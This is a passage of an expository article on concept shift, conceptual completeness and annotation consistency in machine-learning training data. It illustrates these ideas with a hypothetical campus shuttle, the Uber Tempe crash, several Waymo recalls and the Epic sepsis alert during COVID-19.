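# Concept shift and conceptual completeness in the training data of machine-learning systems

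## What it means for a learned concept to differ from the real one

Many machine-learning systems sort things into categories. A vehicle's camera software sorts the shapes ahead into pedestrians, cars and so on, and a hospital alarm sorts patients into those who probably have sepsis and those who probably do not. Each system has its own version of a category such as "pedestrian" or "septic patient", which may not match the one that road users or doctors have in mind. That version can be wrong from the day of release, or it can start out right and go out of date because the world changes or people change what a label means. The system can also lack a category that exists in the world.

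Most of these systems are built by supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each with an input (such as an image or a set of blood-test results) and a label that gives the right answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, until its outputs agree with the labels on most of the examples. Developers hold back some labelled examples and use them to estimate how often the model errs. After release, the model receives inputs without labels, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the new cases resemble the old ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey of methods for recognising inputs unlike those on which a model was trained, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this reliance the closed-world assumption, which is that training, test and operating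 data all come from the same distribution.

In an invented example of these mismatches, a university runs a driverless shuttle on its campus, and the shuttle's detector classifies objects as pedestrians, cyclists, cars or static obstacles. Students also ride e-scooters, for which the detector has no category. Annotators labelled e-scooter riders in the training images as "pedestrian" because the riders stand upright and use the footpath.

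### From the intended concept to the learned one

The *intended concept* is the real-world category or rule that the system is supposed to capture. The *labelled concept* is the category as the annotators' labels express it. The *learned concept* is the category as the trained model applies it, including to inputs that nobody labelled. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of assurance methods, describes training data as an encoding of the requirements that developers want the model to embody. Because the model learns only from examples, it cannot learn any part of the intended concept that the data fail to encode.

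Part of the intended concept can be lost in labelling, because annotators have to decide cases that nobody thought about. The same survey gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the instructions don't cover this case, annotators will choose different labels and the data will contain both. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, uses a related term from Simon Burton and colleagues, the "semantic gap", for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, cites a study by Krause and colleagues that compared two ways of settling hard cases, using eye images labelled by three retinal specialists. The same model made 30% fewer errors,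 in relative terms, when the specialists adjudicated cases than when the labels came from a majority vote.

A model can learn the wrong concept even from flawless labels, because more than one rule can fit the same examples. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* gives the example of animal pictures in which the background correlates with the species. A model trained on them can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Similarly, if nearly every cyclist in the shuttle's training images was riding in the cycle lane, "person in the cycle lane" fits the labels about as well as "person on a bicycle". A detector that has learned the lane rule will score well on held-back images from the same paths but fail on a cyclist who cuts across the lawn. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat such influences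 as sources of perceptual uncertainty, which they propose as a performance measure for writing safety requirements.

### The operating conditions and the safety argument

How much a mismatch matters depends on where the system runs. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists time of day, road type, geographic area, traffic and weather. The shuttle's ODD might be campus roads and shared paths from seven in the morning to seven in the evening, without snow or ice. An input can be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare European traffic sign, which is inside the ODD of a car built for Europe, but which the model may not have learned from the few training images that show it. A Chinese sign is outside that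 ODD.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone has to approve it before deployment, and the operator has to keep it true for as long as the system runs. One claim in the shuttle's safety case might be that the detector misclassifies no more than 2% of the people and objects it encounters.

### Conceptual completeness

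A system's *concept set* is all the categories and distinguishing attributes that its specification, data and model provide for. A system has *conceptual completeness* when its concept set includes every distinction it needs to act safely where it is used, and its training data represent each one. The phrase does not appear to be an established term, though several fields use "complete" in a similar sense.

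A distinction belongs in the concept set if it affects what the system should do. The shuttle doesn't need to tell a spaniel from a terrier, because it should brake for either. But it may well need to tell an e-scooter rider from a walker, even if both are classed as pedestrians, because software that predicts walking pace will misjudge someone who arrives at 20 kilometres an hour. If so, the shuttle's concept set was incomplete from the start, and a low error rate against the labels would not have revealed the gap.

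*Coverage* is narrower. It is the share of the specified concepts, or combinations of them, that the data contain, so measuring it requires a list of those concepts. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, define training data as complete when they contain every concept that an ontology permits. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of thing in a domain, their properties and their relations. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) applies the same idea by comparing each item in a data set with a domain ontology and flagging the biases it finds. Both approaches are useful, but both miss whatever the ontology leaves out. A data set could cover all four of the shuttle's categories in every kind of light, score 100%, and still give no way to pick out an e-scooter. An ontology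 also doesn't determine by itself how detailed the list should be. Wiesbrock and Großmann divide people's heights into four bands and observe that five, six or ten would also be possible. To decide when to stop refining, they add probabilities to the ontology and propose a "uniformity hypothesis", adapted from conventional software testing, where it holds that any two cases with the same combination of features should produce the same behaviour.

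*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) comes closer to conceptual completeness because it starts from hazards. It calls for developers to understand every way a machine-learning component can contribute to a hazardous event, and notes that this understanding may change the range of objects a data set has to include. The paper adds that a checklist can help, but experts still have to judge whether it is sufficient.

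*Balance* concerns the proportions inside the data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* treats balance as internal to the data set, viewed as an abstract object, whereas completeness is judged against the domain in which the system will work. A set with 2,500 images under each of the shuttle's labels is balanced by class but may contain no e-scooters. A data set can also include every listed category but be unbalanced. The AMLAS guidance describes a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%). Women were scarce but present, so a simple list of categories would have shown nothing missing.

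A dataset can be large and still incomplete. For example, ten million images taken before e-scooters reached the campus contain nothing about e-scooters. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) treats data quantity separately from completeness, balancedness and freshness.

The nearest existing usage of "complete" comes from research on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-named concepts and then derive their answer from those. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the definition used in that field: a set of concepts is complete if it suffices to predict the target accurately. Accurate prediction is a weaker requirement than safe action. In the paper's results, variants that allow for unnamed information still accurately predicted the remaining life of industrial equipment from a very incomplete set of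 concepts, so good accuracy is poor evidence that no distinction is missing. An incomplete set can also make a model impossible to improve by correcting its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) tested this kind of correction on bird images. With the complete set of 112 concepts, all the models that let extra information past the named concepts could benefit from correction, including some that had stopped benefiting when concepts were missing, though the gain varied and was minimal for one kind of model.

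### How inputs and labels shift

A concept set that is complete on the day of release can stop matching the world afterwards. The usual way to describe this begins with the joint distribution P(x,y), the probability of meeting input x together with right label y. It factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each label occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels according to the direction of cause. In card fraud, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so they write P(y|x)P(x). In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so they write P(x|y)P(y). In each standard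 kind of shift, one factor changes while the other stays the same.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the right label for each input stays the same. It happens in the shuttle's first winter, because the training images date from summer and early autumn and the morning runs now take place in the dark, amid headlights and reflective strips. Pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians, but the detector has seen few of them in the dark and may miss some. Exporting a car built for US roads to Britain has a similar effect, as Hodge and colleagues note, and so does a camera that starts to blur.

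*Label shift* is a change in how often each known label occurs, P(y), while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. At the start of term, for example, the share of cyclists on campus might double while cyclists look much the same as before. Label shift can also do harm, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues show with a single input variable and two classes, centred on −1.5 and 1.5. When the split between the classes goes from 50:50 to 80:20, the best dividing line moves towards the rarer class, and a classifier that keeps the old line makes more errors than one that uses the new line.

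*Concept shift* is a change in the right label for the same input, that is, a change in P(y|x). When it happens over time, it is called *concept drift*. Many categories can change in this way, such as "cyclist for the purposes of the traffic rules", though the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the idea can seem odd for a category like "cat". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) locates concept shift in domains whose classes depend on a frame of reference. Traffic law is one such frame, and the typology of small vehicles from PBIC, a US information centre on walking and cycling, records that the rules on where these vehicles may go vary by place.

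Suppose the university issues a new rule that the shuttle must treat e-scooter riders as cyclists. Take 10,000 encounters, of which 400 are with e-scooter riders, and assume the detector is wrong in 2% of each group. Before the rule, it makes 200 errors, 8 among the riders and 192 in the other 9,600 encounters. The rule changes neither the camera images nor the detector's outputs, but the 392 riders it labels as pedestrians now count as errors. The total is now at least 584, or 592 if the detector labelled none of the other eight riders as cyclists. The error rate has risen from 2% to about 6%, so the claim in the safety case is now false. Among e-scooter riders alone, the rate has risen from 2% to at least 98%, which the overall rate does not show.

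The rule also raises the share of cyclists by four percentage points, so P(y) has changed as well. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, point out that a change in any one of the distributions forces a change in at least one other. This is still not label shift, because the inputs typical of "cyclist" now include people standing on scooters. A correction that only raised the expected number of cyclists would still leave the riders misclassified. Fixing this requires new labels, and because the data has no "e-scooter" attribute, someone has to go back through all the pedestrian images to find the 400. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the shifts to adapt to, since P(y|x) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

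A *novel class* is a kind of thing that a system encounters in operation but has no category for in its concept set. For example, if a cargo drone lands on the path, the detector can label it a static obstacle or a pedestrian, or miss it, but has no correct answer available. There is also no earlier P(y|x) for drones to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows more generally that where the training and deployment inputs do not overlap, the usual measure of a change in P(y|x) is ill-defined and impossible to estimate from data.

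Authors use these terms differently, so readers have to check each paper's formulas. Hodge and colleagues define label shift in the usual way but illustrate it with a newly added class. Bayram and colleagues also group the arrival of new classes, which they call "concept-evolution", with changes in P(y). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift with P(y|x) held fixed instead of P(x|y). Many writers treat "shift" and "drift" as synonyms, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues recommend calling "dataset shift". The confusion has practical consequences. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) warns that some methods presented as concept drift detectors cannot detect it unless the inputs also change, so a university that bought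 one would get no alert when the new rule took effect.

Researchers also disagree substantively about whether the pure cases are typical. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that P(x) and P(y|x) change together less often than separately, and considered joint changes impossible to solve at the time. Bayram and colleagues write that the two often change together in practice. The later view seems safer to plan around for a vehicle in daily service, since the university could issue its rule in December.

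The inputs that a shuttle records in service arrive without labels, and they can expose only some of these mismatches.

| Mismatch | What changes | Can unlabelled inputs reveal it? | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept departs from intended concept | Nothing; the labels were wrong from the start | No | Clearer definition, relabelling, retraining |
| Learned concept departs from labelled concept | Nothing; the model learned another rule that fits the examples | Not by themselves; it takes tests with known answers | Examples that separate the two rules, retraining |
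| Covariate shift (dark mornings) | P(x) | Yes | Labelled examples from the new conditions, retraining |
| Label shift (more cyclists in term) | P(y) | Yes, if each class still looks the same | Adjusting the model to the new frequencies |
| Concept shift (the e-scooter rule) | P(y\|x) | No, if the inputs stay the same | New definition, relabelling of old examples, retraining |
| Novel class (the cargo drone) | The kinds of thing present | Often, if it looks unlike the training data | Cautious behaviour at first, then a new category with examples |

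## Failures traced to missing or outdated concepts

Because the shuttle's detector has no label for e-scooter riders, it gives each one it detects one of its four existing labels. A classifier of this kind usually produces a score z for each listed class and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The denominator sums over only the listed classes, so the probabilities always add up to one and none is left for a class missing from the list. Suppose the detector gives a rider 0.90 for "pedestrian" and 0.10 for the other three labels together (all the shuttle's numbers are illustrative). The 0.90 means that "pedestrian" fits far better than the other three, which can be true even if "pedestrian" fits badly.

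The label becomes dangerous when the planner, the software that chooses the shuttle's path and speed, uses it to predict what the rider will do. Say the rider is 20 metres from where their paths cross, and the shuttle needs six seconds to clear that point. A pedestrian walking at 5 kilometres an hour would take 14 seconds to get there, so the planner keeps the shuttle moving. But the rider is travelling at 20 kilometres an hour and arrives in less than four seconds, while the shuttle is still in the way.

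A planner can avoid this by predicting from the object's measured speed instead of the speed typical of its class, or by slowing down when the label is uncertain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may allow it to recognise the object. The same report notes that when a system encounters a new kind of vehicle, developers have to change the path planning as well as retrain the perception system. Otherwise, the system could recognise the vehicle but have no suitable way to respond to it.

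### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with a human operator at the wheel. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's recorded data to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

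The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from its tracking history (where the sensors had already detected it) and from a goal typical of its class. The usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as static, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the SUV's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier tracking history.

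| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
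| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision path |

The radar first detected the woman when the SUV was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles an hour, and the system tracked her until the impact. But most times her label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no past movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a history of her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane with the traffic. It did not predict that she would end up in front of the SUV until the last 1.2 seconds. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before the impact, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

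The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber's system had a "pedestrian" category, but it was narrower than the real concept. Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured movement, but only if the label had stayed the same, because the system discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed. This was a separate design fault that could have spoiled the prediction for any moving object whose label kept changing.

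The Tempe crash also shows that an "unknown" category is not enough by itself to prevent an accident. Uber's software put the pedestrian in such a category several times, but it assumed that objects in that category would not move.

The place and hour of the crash were within the conditions in which Uber had chosen to test. The SUV was on a mapped route that the test fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and Uber did not restrict testing at night. Four signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross there, which suggests that the city expected some to try. Three months after the crash, at the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

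The Board named several other causes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one and rarely used the recordings that would have shown whether they were watching the road.

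The braking design made matters worse. Once the software recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If the maximum braking it allowed could not prevent a collision, it would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. Uber also had Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The Board also faulted Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving such tests, and it found that the woman had crossed illegally and that drugs may have impaired her judgement.

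Several of these safeguards could have saved her without any change to the software's concept of a pedestrian. The concept gap helps explain why they were needed even though the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and simulated the crash with a version from September 2018. In the simulation, the new software labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber ran this test itself, and because it had changed several things since the crash, the result doesn't show how much any one change contributed.

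### The pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight in a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where the Waymo car was approaching from behind. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

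Waymo reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). It wrote that the software might incorrectly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the towing vehicle instead of following directly behind it. In a statement carried by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the company blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

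The software may have expected the pickup to move in the direction its wheels and body suggested. That rule works well for vehicles being driven but poorly for one being towed. Waymo reported no cause in the filing and did not disclose whether the software had a category for towed vehicles. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Tempe, where the NTSB had the labels and predictions for every moment. The prediction was clearly wrong, but it is an inference that a missing concept caused the error.

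Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, and Waymo (2024) reported more than 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall. Yet two of its cars collided with the same pickup within minutes of each other. All 444 cars in the recall had the affected software, so if one car misjudged a vehicle, the next was likely to misjudge it too. Anyone who assumed in a safety case that different cars fail independently would have greatly underestimated the chance of the second collision. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

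### The stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December. Its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) does not involve a missing category.

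Waymo's software had features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which included school buses. These features had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would move off to clear the way. The school bus belonged to two categories that called for opposite actions, waiting and clearing the way, and the software acted on the wrong one. A concept set has to settle such conflicts as well as list the categories. In this case, whether the bus was displaying its stop signals should have determined what the car did.

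Waymo's own update had changed how the system applied concepts it already had. The buses and the law had stayed the same, so the failure involved neither concept shift nor a novel class. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It began installing a correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November, before deciding on the recall.

Whether the correction was sufficient is still in dispute. NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the company said the remedy was in place, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

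One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistance worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. The concept set was adequate here, since the question contained the right distinction, but the worker answered it incorrectly. A correction to the priority rule probably would not have prevented that error. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

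### When recognition is not the fault

Other Waymo recalls of 2026 help show the limits of the concept-gap explanation. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed by Waymo, covers 3,791 vehicles. The software had recognised the hazard but responded badly, so more training images of floods would not obviously have helped. As an interim remedy, Waymo reduced the operational design domain to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

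The recall over freeway construction zones is harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars could enter these zones at speed because the software failed to recognise them "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs they did not recognise, which points to a recognition failure. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo gave both explanations for these events without separating them. Fixing a recognition failure calls for better data or labels, while fixing a wrong priority calls for a change in the planner. Waymo's remedy changed both, along with the cars' speed when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

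### The sepsis alert and COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, gives each patient a score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

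| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Over the six weeks between the first two rows, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The model was in use before the pandemic, so its training data could not have included COVID-19 patients. Its only outputs were an alert or no alert, and an alert set off a routine meant for sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that many of these routines are designed for bacterial sepsis and may not suit COVID-19 even when the alert is accurate. The shuttle case was similar, but involved a predicted path instead of a treatment routine.

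It is harder to tell from the counts what kind of shift took place. If nobody altered the model during the study, its alerts depended only on the patients' inputs, so a large rise in alerts is evidence that the inputs, P(x), changed. Part of the change came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which kept some patients away. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share of patients with alerts to only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from higher scores among the patients who were there, and Wong and colleagues suggest that these patients were, on average, more seriously ill.

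Researchers cannot use the counts to distinguish covariate shift from label shift, because a rise in true sepsis would also bring in more patients with abnormal measurements. To test for concept shift, they would need to compare diagnoses for patients with similar measurements before and during the pandemic, and Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, presents the Michigan alert as an example of dataset shift, which it defines as underperformance caused by a mismatch between development and deployment data. Wong and colleagues write only that dataset shift could have caused the increase. Their caution seems right, because alert counts alone cannot establish underperformance.

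Diagnoses would not completely settle the question, because the answer also depends on how researchers define sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* counts patients as septic if a score for organ failure rises by two points and clinicians have ordered at least one blood culture and an antibiotic. So if doctors became more or less willing to give antibiotics to COVID-19 patients, the label could change for patients with the same measurements.

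The model also performed poorly long after the first wave of the pandemic. The same study tested version 1 on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Emergency departments differ from the wards in the 2020 comparison, so these figures can't serve as its baseline, but they are a reason not to attribute every false alarm to the pandemic.

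Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The area under the receiver operating curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Performance still varied widely between institutions and few alerts were correct, so the study recommends that each hospital check the model on its own patients.

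## Defining the concept and labelling it consistently

Uber's "pedestrian" category did not include people crossing away from a crosswalk, and anyone testing a sepsis alert has to choose a definition of sepsis before counting the alert's errors. Both problems start before training, when developers decide what a label means and write down the definition so that other people can apply it consistently.

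In conventional safety software, developers write such decisions down as requirements. High-level requirements state what the software has to do, and low-level requirements state how, often in formulae or pseudo-code, so that a programmer has nothing left to interpret. In machine learning, nobody writes low-level requirements for the model's behaviour, and Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that the training data take their place. The shuttle's developers might write "classify each person as a pedestrian or a cyclist", but only the labelled images determine which class someone pushing a bicycle belongs to.

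Developers should therefore review training data as strictly as they review requirements. Banks and Ashmore start from the checks on low-level requirements in DO-178C, a software safety standard for aircraft, and derive nine properties that the data need. The data should reflect the intent of the high-level requirements, contain no bias, be sufficient, and be correct in form and meaning. They should also include abnormal conditions such as sensor failures, be self-consistent, conform to standards, suit the computer that will run the model, and be verifiable. Banks and Ashmore do not claim the list is complete, and they illustrate it with a fictional drone instead of testing it on a real project.

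The drone example shows why self-consistency is hard to achieve. A neural network uses sensor readings to decide whether the drone is in the air, on approach, landing or landed. A very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce much the same readings as flight, because the laser altimeter picks up stray reflections and the accelerometers register little movement. The label "landing" is correct, but it conflicts with the labels on other examples with similar readings. Adding another sensor might remove the conflict, but giving annotators better instructions would not.

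### Sources of perceptual uncertainty

Czarnecki and Salay separate problems with the definition from problems with the sensors. They describe perception as a triangle that connects real-world situations, the sensor data those situations produce, and a concept that specifies which facts matter. Seven factors can make a model's interpretation of a situation uncertain.

| Factor | Example from the shuttle |
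|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty | Developers and annotators read "cyclist" differently |
| Coverage of situations in development | The training set has few images of dark mornings |
| Uncertainty in the situation | A parked van hides half of a bicycle |
| Sensor properties | The camera is too coarse to show a distant bicycle |
| Labelling uncertainty | A tired annotator picks the wrong class |
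| Model uncertainty | The developers don't know which rule the detector has learned |
| Operational domain uncertainty | A knock puts the camera out of alignment after release |

Conceptual uncertainty matters most at this stage because it makes other factors worse. If people read the same definition differently, developers can't be sure which situations to collect, and annotators give the same image different labels. Czarnecki and Salay's sample definition of a pedestrian, a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, can be read in more than one way. On the campus, "road" might or might not include a shared footpath. "Rider" might or might not include someone standing on an e-scooter, so two careful annotators could label that person differently without either making a mistake. To find such ambiguities, Czarnecki and Salay suggest an expert review of the definition,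 or statistics on how often annotators disagree, together with the annotators' comments.

### Writing and testing the rules

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists for *RE for AI in Practice* about the instructions annotators receive in automated driving. Trouble with rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One researcher said these instructions were mostly written ad hoc. The specialists' recommendations fit into a fairly simple procedure.

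The team first states which decision depends on the label. The shuttle's planner uses "pedestrian" and "cyclist" to predict how someone will move, so the definitions should separate people by how fast they could soon be going. Annotators also need to know what the labels are for. In a companion paper on labelling errors, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a machine-learning expert recalled annotators saying that they could do better work if they knew this.

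The next step is to write rules for what to include and exclude. A first draft for the shuttle might define a cyclist as a person riding a bicycle and a pedestrian as a person on foot, including one pushing a bicycle. It might exclude people on posters.

The team then lists borderline cases, each with a picture, an answer and a reason. The specialists' examples included whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. No list can cover everything, and one specialist pointed out that guidelines cannot be both concise and exhaustive. Another objected to making annotators read 140 pages. When an annotator meets a case nobody foresaw, a short rule with a reason is probably more useful than a long list.

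In a pilot, at least two annotators label the same images without seeing each other's answers. They also shouldn't see labels suggested by software. One specialist described annotators who trusted such suggestions too much and simply approved them. If two people approve the same suggestion this way, they will agree without having judged the image.

The team measures the annotators' agreement, looks at the images they labelled differently, revises the rules and runs another pilot on new images. Finally, it records the version and date of the definition and links every batch of labels to the version the annotators used. One head of research told Saeeda and colleagues that his organisation couldn't trace problems to the versions of the annotations that had caused them. Without such a record, the shuttle's developers could not tell which labels came before the university's new e-scooter rule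 and might need relabelling.

All this costs money, and the specialists described teams that cut planning and manual checks to save it. One of them, a data scientist, said that fixing the resulting errors costs three times as much as proper labelling. That is one person's estimate, but it gives some idea of what a pilot could save.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators label 200 images of people with bicycles, using the shuttle's draft rules (the numbers are again illustrative).

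| | Annotator B: pedestrian | Annotator B: cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: pedestrian | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Annotator A: cyclist | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

They agree on 140 images, so the observed agreement is 140/200 = 0.70. But they would sometimes agree even if they paid no attention to the images. Each of them uses "pedestrian" 60% of the time and "cyclist" 40% of the time. If they gave out labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the images. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance agreement, p_e, towards perfect agreement, where p_o is the observed agreement:

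κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

So the annotators achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance, which is much less impressive than "70% agreement" sounds. Kappa and percentage agreement are easy to confuse. In their paper on labelling errors, Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 for the coding of their interviews and equate it with 80% agreement. With the proportions in the shuttle's pilot, a kappa of 0.8 would require about 90% agreement.

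The choice of images also affects the result. If the 200 images were part of a set of 10,000, and the annotators agreed on all the others, the overall agreement would be 99.4%. Kappa would also be close to 1 if both labels were common. With scores this high, few people would look for the 60 disputed images. A pilot should therefore contain many borderline cases, and the team should report agreement on those separately.

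A majority vote would hide the problem even more thoroughly. With only two possible labels, a third annotator's vote gives each of the 60 disputed images a two-to-one majority, and all 200 labels in the finished data set look equally certain. If several people share the third vote, nearly identical images may get opposite labels. If one person casts it every time, that person's reading of "cyclist" becomes the definition, although nobody has written it down or approved it.

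Looking at the disputed images is more useful. Say 44 of them show someone standing astride a stationary bicycle, which the draft rules don't mention, and the other 16 show someone too distant or too poorly lit to make out. The team adds a rule to label people astride a bicycle "cyclist", because the planner has to allow for them riding off within a second or two. If a second pilot has the same mix of images and the new rule settles all the astride cases, the annotators will agree on 184 of 200, and kappa will rise to about 0.84. More rules won't help with the remaining 16, because the uncertainty comes from the situation or the camera.

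### Keeping disagreement or settling it

The team still has to decide what label to give those 16 images. One option is to keep the disagreement in the training data. If three out of five annotators choose "pedestrian" and two choose "cyclist", the label can be 0.6 and 0.4 instead of a single class. A classifier usually learns by reducing a quantity called cross-entropy loss, which for this image is

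L = −(0.6 log p_pedestrian + 0.4 log p_cyclist)

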